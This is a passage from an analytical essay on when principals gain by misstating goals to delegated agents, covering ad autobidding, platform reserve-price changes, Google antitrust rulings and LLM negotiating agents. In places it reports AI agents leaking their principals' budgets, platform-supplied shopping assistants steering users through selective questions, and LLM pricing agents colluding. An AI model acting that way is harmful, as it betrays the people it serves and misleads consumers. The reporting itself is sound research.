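Three of the models tried to correct for the cap but miscalculated, which gave their clients more reason to lie than before. Telling an agent about a limit restores a client's incentive to be honest only if the agent can work out how to adjust for it.

### Loyal agents that are still worth misleading

The rival in the bid-cap example is a random number, so it can't respond to anything the principal does. In Kolumbus and Nisan's Cournot example, the rival can respond, and a firm that understates its cost earns more because the rival's agent cuts its output. The preprint's rule wrongly implies that honesty is optimal here, since both firms' agents are loyal and have zero within-range regret when the other firm's output is fixed.

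The same problem arises with budgets. In Alimohammadi and colleagues' model, when an advertiser wants as much value as possible within its budget, its agent pursues exactly that goal, taking the other agents' bids as fixed. The agent is loyal, but second-price auctions still fail AIC, which compares outcomes after all the agents have adjusted.

The difference is especially large in the second-price auction with learning agents. Kolumbus and Nisan show that if a principal with a value of 40 cents reports honestly against one with a value of 50, the rival's bids end up evenly spread between 40 and 50 cents. If the rival kept bidding that way, the first principal could win the clicks by reporting $1, but would pay about 45 cents on average and so lose about 5 cents per click. Reporting $1 is profitable only because it changes what the rival's agent learns.

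The gain from a false report therefore has two parts. One is what the principal would gain if the other agents kept playing as before, and the other is what changes once they respond:

| Example | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from lying if others don't respond | Payoff from lying after others respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bid: reports 380 instead of 200 | 29.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Profit-seeking shop: target of $8 instead of $15 | $65 | $115 | $115 |
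| Cournot firm: cost of 3/8 instead of 1/2 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Click market: budget of $100 instead of $120 | 26 sales | 22.5 sales | 28.5 sales |
| Learning agents: value of $1 instead of 40 cents | 0 | −5 cents | 13 cents |

In the first two rows, rivals are assumed not to react, and the lie helps the principal by correcting its own agent's behavior. In the last three, the lie makes a loyal agent play worse for its principal, who gains only from how rivals respond. The click market's 28.5 sales also depend on the agents settling in an equilibrium that they would tend to move away from.

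The rule stays true if the payoff includes the other agents' responses. The most a principal can gain by lying is then the difference between the best final outcome that any report would lead to and the outcome of the honest report. But a loyal agent no longer guarantees that this difference is zero, and that guarantee is what made the rule useful.

The preprint's claim to unify the autobidding results is therefore too strong, although its rule explains some of them. For example, in a first-price auction where agents have only targets and must bid uniformly, no agent responds to another principal's report, so honesty is optimal if the agent is loyal.

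The preprint states that its results on limits assume that the other agents keep to their honest actions. It also considers two cases where every principal can change its report. One is a second-price auction in which each agent bids the value its principal reports. Each agent has a single best bid, whatever the others do. If those bids are still possible under a limit, each principal can exaggerate just enough to produce its agent's best bid, and the winners and prices are the same as without the limit.

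The other case is a stag hunt, in which two agents do best by cooperating to hunt stag but can each hunt hare as a safer option. An agent that hunts hare always gets 3. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing. In the preprint's version, an honest opponent's agent hunts stag half the time, so hunting stag against it earns an average of 2, less than the 3 from hunting hare. A limit that turns every stag hunt into a hare hunt leaves the best response to an honest opponent reachable, so by the preprint's measure the principals lose nothing. But without the limit, both principals could have submitted reports that made their agents hunt stag, and neither would have wanted to change. The limit removes that equilibrium and reduces the total payoff from 8 to 6.

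### Two reasons to misstate a goal

A principal may have reason to misstate its goal because its agent would not pursue the true goal faithfully, or because other agents will react to what its agent does. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a 2024 paper on AI agents that act for different people, draws a related distinction between agents that fail to follow their principals' preferences and agents that fail to work well together. Other agents' reactions are a bit different from a failure to work well together, since a principal can profit from them at its rivals' expense.

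The timing of the gain can help a principal tell which reason applies. A lie that corrects a badly aimed agent brings a gain as soon as the agent changes its bids. In the Cournot market, the click market and the auction with learning agents, the lie loses money at first and brings a gain only after rivals adjust. An advertiser that tries a false target for a few days could therefore detect a badly aimed agent but miss a gain that depends on rivals adjusting. Real results are noisy, though, and both reasons can apply at once. For example, a profit-seeking firm that uses a tCPA form against learning rivals may want both to correct its own agent's goal and to influence its rivals.

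The principal also needs different knowledge in each case. To get around the bid cap, it needs to know how its own agent turns reports into bids, which it can learn by trying different reports. To gain from rivals' reactions, it also has to predict how their agents will respond. Kolumbus and Nisan describe this as a kind of "theory of mind", which the agents lack.

A better agent removes the first reason for lying. If the shop's agent maximized profit at $15 a sale, the shop could enter $15. The second reason remains if the agent is better only at responding to what the others are doing now.

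An agent that predicted its rivals' reactions could remove both, at least against rivals that adapt. In the Cournot example, such an agent would know that firm 2's agent always moves to its best response. Told the true cost of 1/2, it would choose an output of 1/4 and earn 1/32, which its principal could otherwise get only by lying. But if both agents commit to 1/4 and wait for the other to cut back, the price falls to 1/2, the cost of making each unit, and neither firm earns anything.

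## Stating a goal when the platform may change the rules

In the cases so far, the platform ran the auction it had announced, and principals gained from false reports by correcting their own agents or influencing their rivals' agents. A platform that can change the rules after seeing what an advertiser asked for can use that information to charge more, so the advertiser has to consider how much its stated goal reveals.

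Mehta and Perlroth study this problem as a game between a platform and an advertiser that cares about profit:

1. The platform announces a second-price auction with a reserve price, which is the least it will accept for a query.
2. The advertiser chooses a bidding format and enters a number.
3. The platform may change the reserve price.
4. The agent bids, and the auction runs under the final rules.

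The advertiser can give the agent either a marginal bid or a target cost per acquisition (tCPA). A marginal bid is the most the advertiser will pay for any one sale, and the agent bids that amount. A tCPA limits only the average cost per sale. Without stage 3 of the game, a well-chosen target gives the same result as the best marginal bid.

### A reserve price that matches the bid

Mehta and Perlroth start with one advertiser and no rivals. The websites that own the ad space set a minimum price for each query. The paper gives formulas for any distribution of prices, and the numbers below come from applying them to a simple case.

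Suppose every query leads to a sale worth 0.8 to the advertiser, and minimum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bid of 0.4 then wins 40% of the queries.

If the advertiser trusted the platform to keep an announced reserve of zero, it would bid 0.8. It would win 0.8 of the queries at an average price of 0.4, pay 0.32 and make a profit of 0.32. But the platform would learn from the bid that the advertiser will pay up to 0.8 for each query. The platform can then raise the reserve to 0.8 and collect 0.64 for the same queries, which leaves the advertiser with no profit.

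An advertiser that expects this will bid less, because the second-price auction has in effect become a first-price auction. The advertiser will pay its own bid b on everything it wins, so its profit is (0.8 − b) × b. That is highest at a bid of 0.4, where the advertiser and the platform each earn 0.16.

Suppose the advertiser instead enters a target of 0.4. The agent spends 0.4 per sale on average, so the platform earns 0.4 times the number of sales and can earn more only by selling more. With a reserve of zero, the cheap queries lower the average enough for the agent to buy everything priced up to 0.8, and the platform earns 0.32. If the platform raises the reserve to 0.2, the cheap queries cost more and the agent can afford fewer expensive ones. It buys about 0.75 of the queries, and revenue falls to 0.30. The platform therefore earns the most by leaving the reserve at zero.

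| What the advertiser enters | Final reserve | Sales | Advertiser's profit | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal bid of 0.8, platform keeps its promise | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Marginal bid of 0.8, platform changes the reserve | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Marginal bid of 0.4, platform changes the reserve | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Target of 0.4, platform free to change the reserve | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

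An advertiser that distrusts the platform halves its marginal bid, but its best target is still 0.4, the same as on a platform that always keeps its word.

The marginal bid is a problem partly because it applies to every query. Mehta and Perlroth note that an advertiser that knew each query's price and could bid on each query separately would get the same queries as in the second-price auction. It could bid just above each price, so matching the reserve to its bid would gain the platform almost nothing.

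### What a target or a budget still gives away

A target protects the advertiser only if it is low enough. If the advertiser entered its full value of 0.8 as the target, the platform could sell it every query and raise the reserve to about 0.77, where the advertiser's average cost reaches 0.8 and its profit falls to zero. Google's August 2026 change, which moved budget-limited campaigns closer to their stated targets, also makes it more costly to set the target too high.

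A budget without a target offers even less protection. The advertiser in Mehta and Perlroth's example has no budget, but we can extend the example by adding one. If the advertiser states only a budget of 0.16, its agent buys about 0.57 sales when the reserve is zero and 0.4 sales when the reserve is 0.4. The platform collects 0.16 either way, so it has no reason to keep the reserve low, and it has a reason to raise the reserve if it can sell the leftover queries to someone else.

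### Does the platform gain too?

In the example, the platform earns twice as much from the target as from the marginal bid. Mehta and Perlroth prove that the platform always earns more from the target if the density of queries at each price, multiplied by that price, never falls as prices rise.

The paper also gives a market where the condition fails because most queries are cheap. For prices above 1, the share of queries priced at or below p is 1 − 1/p. An advertiser that values a sale at 100 pays the platform 9 with a marginal bid and 4.6 with a target. The paper states that the marginal bid earns the platform more at every value in this market, but its formulas show this only for values above about 12.

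The paper also claims, correctly, that the target's revenue advantage has no upper limit, but its example contains an error. With the correct bids, the target in that example never raises revenue by a factor of more than about 2.7. Suppose instead that each sale is worth $1, and that ten sales are available at 1 cent each and ten more at 60 cents each. If the platform can match the reserve to the bid, the advertiser makes $9.90 by bidding 1 cent and only $8 by bidding 60 cents, so it bids 1 cent and the platform collects 10 cents. With a target of 30.5 cents, the agent buys all 20 sales and the platform collects $6.10.

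A platform would still prefer to be able to make a binding promise. If advertisers' values and prices are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best promise is a reserve of 0.5, which earns the platform an average of 0.208 per advertiser. Without a promise, the platform earns 0.167 when advertisers state targets and 0.083 when they submit marginal bids. The advertiser with a value of 0.8 would make 0.195 under the promise, less than it would make by stating a target on a platform that can't commit.

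The choice of format depends on what the advertiser believes the platform will do. An advertiser that wrongly expects the platform to lower its reserve price from 0.5 to zero will enter a target of 0.4 and win nothing, because every query costs at least 0.5. Mehta and Perlroth conclude that even a platform that keeps its promises may gain by offering targets, since targets appeal to advertisers who doubt those promises.

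### When there are rivals

Rivals make the problem much harder, because their agents may respond to the advertiser's bids. Mehta and Perlroth don't solve for the equilibrium or the platform's revenue in this case, but they prove that the advertiser still expects more profit from a target.

The proof compares any marginal bid, say 40 cents a sale, with a target of the same amount. With the marginal bid, the platform sets the reserve at 40 cents a sale on every query the advertiser wins, so the advertiser pays an average of 40 cents. With the target, the platform could do the same, so whatever it does must earn it at least as much in total. The advertiser can't be paying less while its rivals make up the difference, because the platform could have collected that money from the rivals under the marginal bid by setting their reserves. So the advertiser pays at least as much in total as it would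 with the marginal bid, still at 40 cents a sale, and therefore gets at least as many sales.

This argument requires a platform that can set a different reserve for every bidder on every query, and rivals that never bid above their own values. If the platform can set only one reserve for the advertiser across all queries, the theorem also requires all rivals with targets to end up bidding the same amount per expected sale. A single rival always meets this condition, but several rivals with different targets usually won't.

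### Can advertisers catch a change?

Mehta and Perlroth both worked at Google when they wrote the paper, so they were explaining the appeal of a format their employer sells. Their affiliation doesn't affect the proofs, but it is a reason to look closely at the assumptions.

The researchers point out that their game happens only once. Real advertisers deal with a platform every day and can run experiments, compare reports over time and leave if prices rise. Outside audits can also give advertisers confidence that the auction works as described. The researchers suggest that targets may still appeal to advertisers who fear changes too small to notice, or who find monitoring too expensive.

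AdExchanger's *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286 page search antitrust ruling against Google* quotes a US federal judge's finding that Google raised text-ad prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks" to its auctions. According to the judge, the only apparent limits on those prices were advertiser outcry and bad publicity. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports a further finding that Google raised prices in small steps to avoid a backlash.

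The quoted findings don't distinguish advertisers with targets from advertisers with marginal bids, so they don't show whether targets protected anyone. But they suggest that advertisers' own monitoring is a weak safeguard, at least against gradual changes.

In September 2025, the court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions. Digiday reports that the remedies last six years and that a five-member technical committee will review the disclosures. The court did not require Google to give advertisers more data on individual queries, so advertisers may still find it hard to check what they paid.

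### Auctions that give the seller no reason to cheat

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, ask which auctions a seller would run honestly even if nobody could check. They assume the seller communicates with each bidder privately. A safe deviation breaks the rules but leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation for what it sees. For example, if a bidder offers $100 in a second-price auction and the seller charges it $99, the bidder can't tell whether a rival really bid $99. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the seller more than following the rules.

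The second-price auction is therefore not credible. The first-price auction is credible because the winner will notice if it pays anything other than its own bid. The ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, is also credible if the seller sets the best reserve price. The seller could invent rival bids to push the price up, but the risk that the real bidder will drop out outweighs the gain.

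Akbarpour and Li consider auctions that maximize revenue and in which only winners pay, with bidders whose values are independent draws from one distribution. They prove that no such auction can take sealed bids, make honest bidding a dominant strategy and also be credible. The first-price, second-price and ascending auctions each have two of these properties.

A sealed bid in a second-price auction reveals the bidder's full value before the seller names the price. An ascending auction never reveals how high the winner would have gone, but Akbarpour and Li note that some internet ad auctions have to finish within milliseconds, which leaves no time for several rounds. An ad platform that wants to sell this quickly has to choose between a first-price auction, in which advertisers shade their bids, and a second-price auction, in which they have to trust the platform. The moves to first-price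 auctions in 2019 and 2020 are consistent with this, though platforms may have had other motives.

With Mehta and Perlroth's target, the advertiser submits one number in advance, gets the second-price result, and deals with a platform that has no reason to cheat. This seems to avoid the conflict, partly because Akbarpour and Li's result covers only auctions that maximize revenue, and the zero reserve does not maximize it. The target also protects the advertiser without hiding much. In the one-bidder model, the platform can work out from the target how much the advertiser would pay for one more sale, but charging that much for every sale would exceed the target average.

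Even a first-price auction may not be credible if the seller's costs are private. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the revenue-maximizing first-price auction then gives the seller a reason to break the rules. The seller can collect some of the bids and then treat the last bidder as if the seller's costs were different. An ascending auction can still be credible. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes a two-round cryptographic auction that is also credible and keeps honest bidding optimal, under a condition on how bidders' values vary.

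### When the platform also supplies the agent

Mehta and Perlroth let the platform change reserve prices but not the agent's behaviour. A platform that supplies the agent can influence both.

In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, partly for the way its tools bid on advertisers' behalf. According to the announcement, published in EU Reporter as *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, Google Ads avoided competing exchanges and bid mainly on Google's own, AdX. The Commission also found that Google's software for publishers gave AdX the best rival bid in advance. An advertiser could state its goal perfectly and still get a worse result because its agent was bidding on fewer exchanges.

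A US judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized two ad technology markets, but in September 2026 she refused to make it sell AdX. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes her view that "lack of trust alone" cannot justify a sale. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that Google must instead provide a file for each ad it serves, showing the candidate prices, any adjustments and why the winner won. A monitor will also have access to Google's source code. The order runs for six years. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google will appeal the ruling on its publishing tool.

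Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the European Commission thinks only selling part of the business would fix the same conduct. The US remedy is meant to make cheating easier to detect, while a sale would remove much of the motive for it. Neither has been in place long enough for anyone to know which works better. The US order deals mainly with Google's exchange and its tools for publishers, because the judge rejected the government's claim about Google's ad network for advertisers.

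A platform can also build its own interests into the agent's goal. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for bidding software, gives the agent the advertiser's budget and cost limits and adds objectives for the platform. One possible objective is to keep total platform revenue from falling below what a baseline strategy would bring in. An agent with this constraint may have to spend more than its advertiser's goal requires, so it doesn't act only for the advertiser. The benchmark shows how researchers frame the problem and is not evidence that any platform's agents work this way.

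### Independent agents and agents of one's own

An advertiser can use an independent firm's agent instead, but the advertiser loses some of the protection of a target. In Mehta and Perlroth's game, the agent bids after the platform sets the reserve, so it can bid less if the reserve is higher. An outside agent bids first, so if the platform then raises the reserve to match its bid, the agent overpays in that auction and can only lower its later bids. Over time, the platform would still find that it loses sales when it sets high reserves.

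The independent firm may have its own reasons to cheat. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who takes a 10% commission, quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked, and keeps the difference. The buyer and seller would have to compare prices to find out.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) discusses the same choice for AI agents that shop for consumers. It compares "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform supplies, with agents that users bring themselves. A platform's agent is easy to start using and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users toward products that suit the platform and make it harder for them to leave. A user's own agent can compare several platforms and keeps more information private, but it costs more to maintain, and a platform may slow it down or block it. The paper predicts these effects from economic reasoning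 and does not measure them. One of the researchers works for Amazon.

A platform still influences users who bring their own agents, because it decides what those agents see. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found in shopping experiments that an "Overall Pick" label made agents much more likely to choose a product, while a "Sponsored" label made them less likely to. A platform that wants to promote a product to these agents would do better to endorse it than to label it as an ad.

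The platform may do this without intending to. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes agents that favour whatever appears first. If the top positions go to the sellers who bid most, a ranking system that learns from revenue can come to exploit this bias even if nobody at the platform knows about it.

### Who asks the questions

A shopping assistant can also affect the goal while the user is still stating it. Suppose a platform earns more from a heavily cushioned running shoe. Its assistant might ask how much cushioning the buyer wants but never ask about width, which matters more to the buyer. Even if the buyer answers truthfully and the assistant recommends the best shoe for those answers, the buyer gets the wrong shoe.

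*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this in simulation, including cases where the sponsored product is the best one. A more elaborate safeguard provided little benefit beyond that of asking neutral questions. The paper makes no claim about harm to real consumers.

Disclosure is harder here than with an ordinary ad, which users can often recognize and skip. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that advises a user to check reviews before buying. The user can't tell from the words alone whether this is neutral advice or a way to promote a particular review site. According to the paper, few examples have been deployed so far, and one of them, sponsored follow-up questions in the search engine Perplexity, has reportedly ended.

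## How far the results carry over to language-model agents

An advertiser enters a budget or a target in a form, whereas the principal of a language-model agent can write any instruction, such as "find me a used road bike, pay $80 at most, and be friendly about it". Companies already negotiate through such agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The theorems on misreporting rely on many assumptions about ad auctions and bidding software, only some of which hold for agents that bargain in words.

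### Misunderstood, outplayed, or misled on purpose

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company set up in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Their answers became the agents' written instructions. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without human involvement. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

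One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent was working from an incomplete instruction, since a short interview can easily miss what someone already owns. In another case the agent was weak. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold a broken bike for $38, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold it for $65 on behalf of the same seller and to the same buyer. A seller who would take $40 but tells its agent never to go below $60 has misstated its goal on purpose.

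The autobidding theorems concern only deliberate misstatement. A longer interview could have prevented the snowboard purchase, and a stronger model got a better price for the bike. But neither longer interviews nor stronger models would stop a principal from gaining by a lie that changes how other agents behave. We can't tell from Project Deal whether any participant lied, because Anthropic didn't compare the stated prices with what people would really have accepted.

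Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), studied how well people write instructions. Each participant wrote two prompts for agents negotiating over a 2020 Toyota Camry, one for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus that rose with their agents' share and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

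All participants had the same goal, but *Agentic Interactions* reports that outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while embeddings (numerical representations of text) explained 63%. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". The participants chose their instructions strategically, but the study examined who wrote better prompts, not whether the prompts stated true limits.

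### A prompt can hold more than a number

Honesty is easy to define when someone only has to enter one number in a form, but a prompt usually contains much more. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of test negotiations for personal agents, each agent receives a price at which to accept automatically, a limit it must never go below, and a memory of facts about its principal, several of them sensitive. In 47% of the situations, the principal also forbids the agent to mention a particular fact.

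A buyer who values the Camry at $22,000 can tell the agent "never pay more than $20,000". This would be false as a statement of what the car is worth to the buyer, but a command is neither true nor false. The buyer is using the agent as a commitment device, as Schelling described. In the Cournot example, firm 1 could likewise tell its agent to produce 1/4 instead of reporting a false cost.

The results on budgets and targets apply least directly to language-model agents, because they cover only lies that can be stated as a single number. Kolumbus and Nisan's more general results apply better to these agents than to advertising, because a prompt can include the false payoffs that some of those results require.

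A principal can also change its agent's behaviour without stating anything false. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) compared two prompts for pricing agents in a market with two sellers. One stressed long-run profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a rival sells more units. Agents with the first prompt also said this when asked, but they earned much higher profits, close to a monopolist's. Both agents in each run had the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what one seller would gain by changing only its own.

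Instructions about tone seem to matter less, at least in Project Deal. Some participants asked for friendly bargaining and others for lowball offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for almost all of the difference. They may have owned better things, so we can't conclude that asking more for the same item would have raised its price.

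Anthropic had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It estimated that the chance of a sale was 5 percentage points higher with aggressive instructions, but the uncertainty range runs from roughly 8 points lower to 18 points higher. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a much larger competition in which people wrote the agents' prompts. Liang and Xu count 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. According to MIT Sloan, agents' warmth and dominance were consistently associated with how well they did.

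Theorists have started to treat these choices as games between principals, which can be defined without the idea of an honest report. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts where neither player could do better by changing only their own prompt. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), each principal's move is the choice of a model. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that the equilibria of such design games can be collectively harmful, just as the equilibrium of the Cournot meta-game harmed both firms.

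### Agents that miss the best move

In Alimohammadi and colleagues' study, advertisers have no need to correct their own agents because the agents bid as well as possible. But language models sometimes miss the best move, even when it is simple.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studied language-model bidders in auctions where bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Many bid below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but is a mistake here. One Gemini bidder with a value of $17 bid $8.50, reasoning that half its value was a good starting point.

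A principal who knew that its agent bid half the reported value could double its report and get the right bid. But another Gemini bidder, with a value of $44, bid $43.90, and doubling that report could produce a bid of nearly $88. A principal has more reason to correct for an unreliable agent, but the correction is also riskier.

Liang and Xu measured agents' mistakes more systematically. A seller and a buyer negotiated over a quantity and a total payment, taking turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Liang and Xu wrote every prompt and compared the results of 9,840 negotiations with a computed equilibrium.

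The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The weakest of the three model tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest tier never did. A seller with a weak agent might claim a unit cost of 33 to leave a safety margin, but would not need to with a top model.

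It is harder to say how much a stronger model helps its principal against the other side. In two of Project Deal's four parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20.

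Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the stronger of two OpenAI models captured more of the gains when they bargained with each other, but strength didn't predict which model would do better when the two came from different companies. For example, Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google.

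A principal may also be unable to tell that its agent needs correcting. Participants in Project Deal rated deals made by Opus and Haiku agents as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

### Agents that settle somewhere else

AIC is about the equilibria that agents reach, but language-model agents may not reach one. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested them in games, including one like Cournot competition. When the prompts described a non-zero-sum game with several rounds, the agents tended to cooperate and did not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

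Cooperation between the agents could remove the gain from lying in the Cournot example. If both firms report honestly and their agents cooperate by producing 1/8 each, the price is 3/4 and each firm earns 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. Firm 1 earned the same amount from its best lie against an honest firm with a no-regret agent. A lie that made firm 1's agent more aggressive might also end the cooperation.

Kolumbus and Nisan's results depend on rivals' agents learning from experience. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found reasons to doubt that language-model agents learn well enough. They simulated markets for expert services, such as medical or legal advice, in which sellers know more about buyers' needs than the buyers do.

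Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. A buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and solving it was worth $10. A treatment that cost the seller $6 solved both kinds, while one that cost $2 solved only small problems. Under the loosest rules, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer who stayed out of the market got $1.60. The researchers chose whether the sellers' goal was their own payoff, fairness, the total payoff, or nothing specific.

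When the agents played once under the loosest rules, buyers stayed out unless the sellers' goal was to maximize the total payoff. When they played 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers entered, but self-interested sellers kept cheating them. In the version where buyers could recognize individual sellers, the four buyers together earned $55, compared with the roughly $102 they would have earned by staying out every round.

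In the long run, a no-regret agent would do at least as well as if it had always stayed out. Sixteen rounds are too few to prove that these buyers would never learn, but almost all of them were still entering at the end. If a rival's agent learns this poorly, a firm can't count on a false cost report to make that agent cut its output.

### Deals that happen once

Ad agents compete in a long series of auctions, but Project Deal's participants sold each item only once. Katz's objection to secret contracts is stronger for one-time sales, since a rival's agent has no chance to learn from the effects of a hidden instruction.

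Conversation can partly replace repetition, because each agent immediately sees what the other refuses. A buyer's agent with a $20,000 limit, for example, will refuse to pay $20,500 for the Camry. Suppose two agents always settle halfway between the limits they are given. If the buyer would pay up to $22,000 and the seller would accept as little as $18,000, honest limits lead to a price of $20,000. If the buyer claims a limit of $20,000, the price falls to $19,000. If the seller also claims a minimum of $21,000, the agents find no acceptable price, and each side loses the $2,000 it would have gained from an honest deal.

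Principals also have a reason to lie to language-model agents that they usually don't have with bidding software, because these agents may tell the other side what they know. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation. MIT Sloan warns that others can easily trick AI negotiators into revealing private information. One agent in Project Deal advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, the whole budget Anthropic had given its principal.

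Suppose a renter would pay up to $2,400 a month and has an agent that leaks whatever budget it receives. If the landlord then asks for exactly the leaked amount, the stated budget works like a bid in a first-price auction, and the renter should state less than $2,400. Mehta and Perlroth's advertiser halved its marginal bid for the same reason. By understating the budget, the renter risks losing an apartment that costs $2,300 but can save money in a single negotiation. An instruction to keep the budget secret would let the renter state it honestly, if the agent followed the instruction.

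### Markets with different rules

An advertiser usually knows roughly how the auction works, but a shopping agent's user may not know what kind of sale to expect, because the agent may haggle with one seller, face a fixed price from another and bid in an auction for a third. The false $20,000 limit saves the Camry buyer $1,000 when the agents split the difference. But if a seller has a fixed price of $21,000, the agent walks away and the buyer pays the dealer $22,000, so the same lie costs the buyer $1,000.

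Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested agents under several sets of rules for matching people with employers or schools. Under one of these, deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their first choices, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. No match is final until the end, so an applicant loses nothing by listing a popular employer first. Under the Boston mechanism, each acceptance is final immediately, so applicants can gain by listing a safer choice first.

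The researchers supplied the preferences, so no principal chose what to tell an agent. Agents submitted true rankings under deferred acceptance much more often than people had in comparable experiments. Central mechanisms also generally gave more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation between agents. But the agents' honesty didn't follow the theory exactly, because they were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, where lying can't help an applicant, than under a modified version of deferred acceptance, where it sometimes can.

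An agent that honestly reports what its principal tells it can give the principal a reason to lie to it. Suppose a job seeker prefers firm X to firm Y and firm Y to firm Z. X will reject her, and Y would choose her over a rival who lists Y first. Under deferred acceptance, she can report her ranking honestly and get Y after X rejects her. Under the Boston mechanism, the same ranking leaves her at Z, because Y has already hired the rival by the time she applies there. To get Y, she would have to tell an agent that passes on her ranking unchanged that Y is her favourite, but she could safely tell the truth to an agent that knew to list Y first.

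### Predicting what a false goal will do

Even a principal that knows the rules has to predict how other agents will react. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved more alike in competitive games than in cooperative ones, where they differed across developers and model generations. A prompt that works well against one model may fail against another or against its next version.

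Liang and Xu found large differences of this kind. In negotiations between top models from two companies, swapping which model bought and which sold shifted the buyer's share of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. A principal often won't know which model the other side is using.

Small changes in instructions can also reverse the effect of a market rule. Erlei and Meub's sellers cheated almost all the time, whether their goal was their own payoff or they had no stated goal. But letting buyers recognize individual sellers reduced the buyers' total income from $160 to $55 when the sellers were self-interested, and raised it from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated goal.

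Lies that have to be precise are unattractive when the rival's agent is a language model, because its reaction is much harder to calculate than that of an agent following a simple bidding rule. Even against such a simple agent in the click market, a small error in the stated budget could lose the shop more than half its sales.

### Has anyone tested it directly?

No published experiment appears to have given people a true goal, let them state any goal to their own language-model agent, and measured how often they lied and whether lying helped them. Imas and colleagues came close, since their participants had a known goal, a financial reason to write their prompts strategically, and unlimited practice. Someone could still check how many of those prompts gave false limits.

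Dube's *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) compared honest and false reports in its bid-cap test on 25 models, but a program chose all the reports. Erlei and Meub mention an earlier experiment in which human sellers did choose to delegate. Sellers who cared about their customers could out-compete selfish ones by using an agent whose goal buyers could see. This shows the value of committing to a goal publicly, which is different from lying about it secretly.

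Erlei and Meub's own simulations also suggest that a firm that wants only profit might earn more by giving its agent a fairer goal than its own. When buyers could verify which treatment they had received, sellers earned the most if they were told to care about fairness. But the researchers gave all four sellers in a market the same goal, so we don't know whether one firm would gain by doing this alone.

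Liang and Xu came closest to a direct test, using patience instead of a price limit. Each agent's prompt gave a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after each extra round. At 0.9, a one-round delay reduces the value by 10%. Agents exchange offers within seconds, so the number in the prompt doesn't have to match how much the firm really loses from a delay. They tried prompts with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, kept the other side at 0.9, and calculated each firm's payoff using its true patience.

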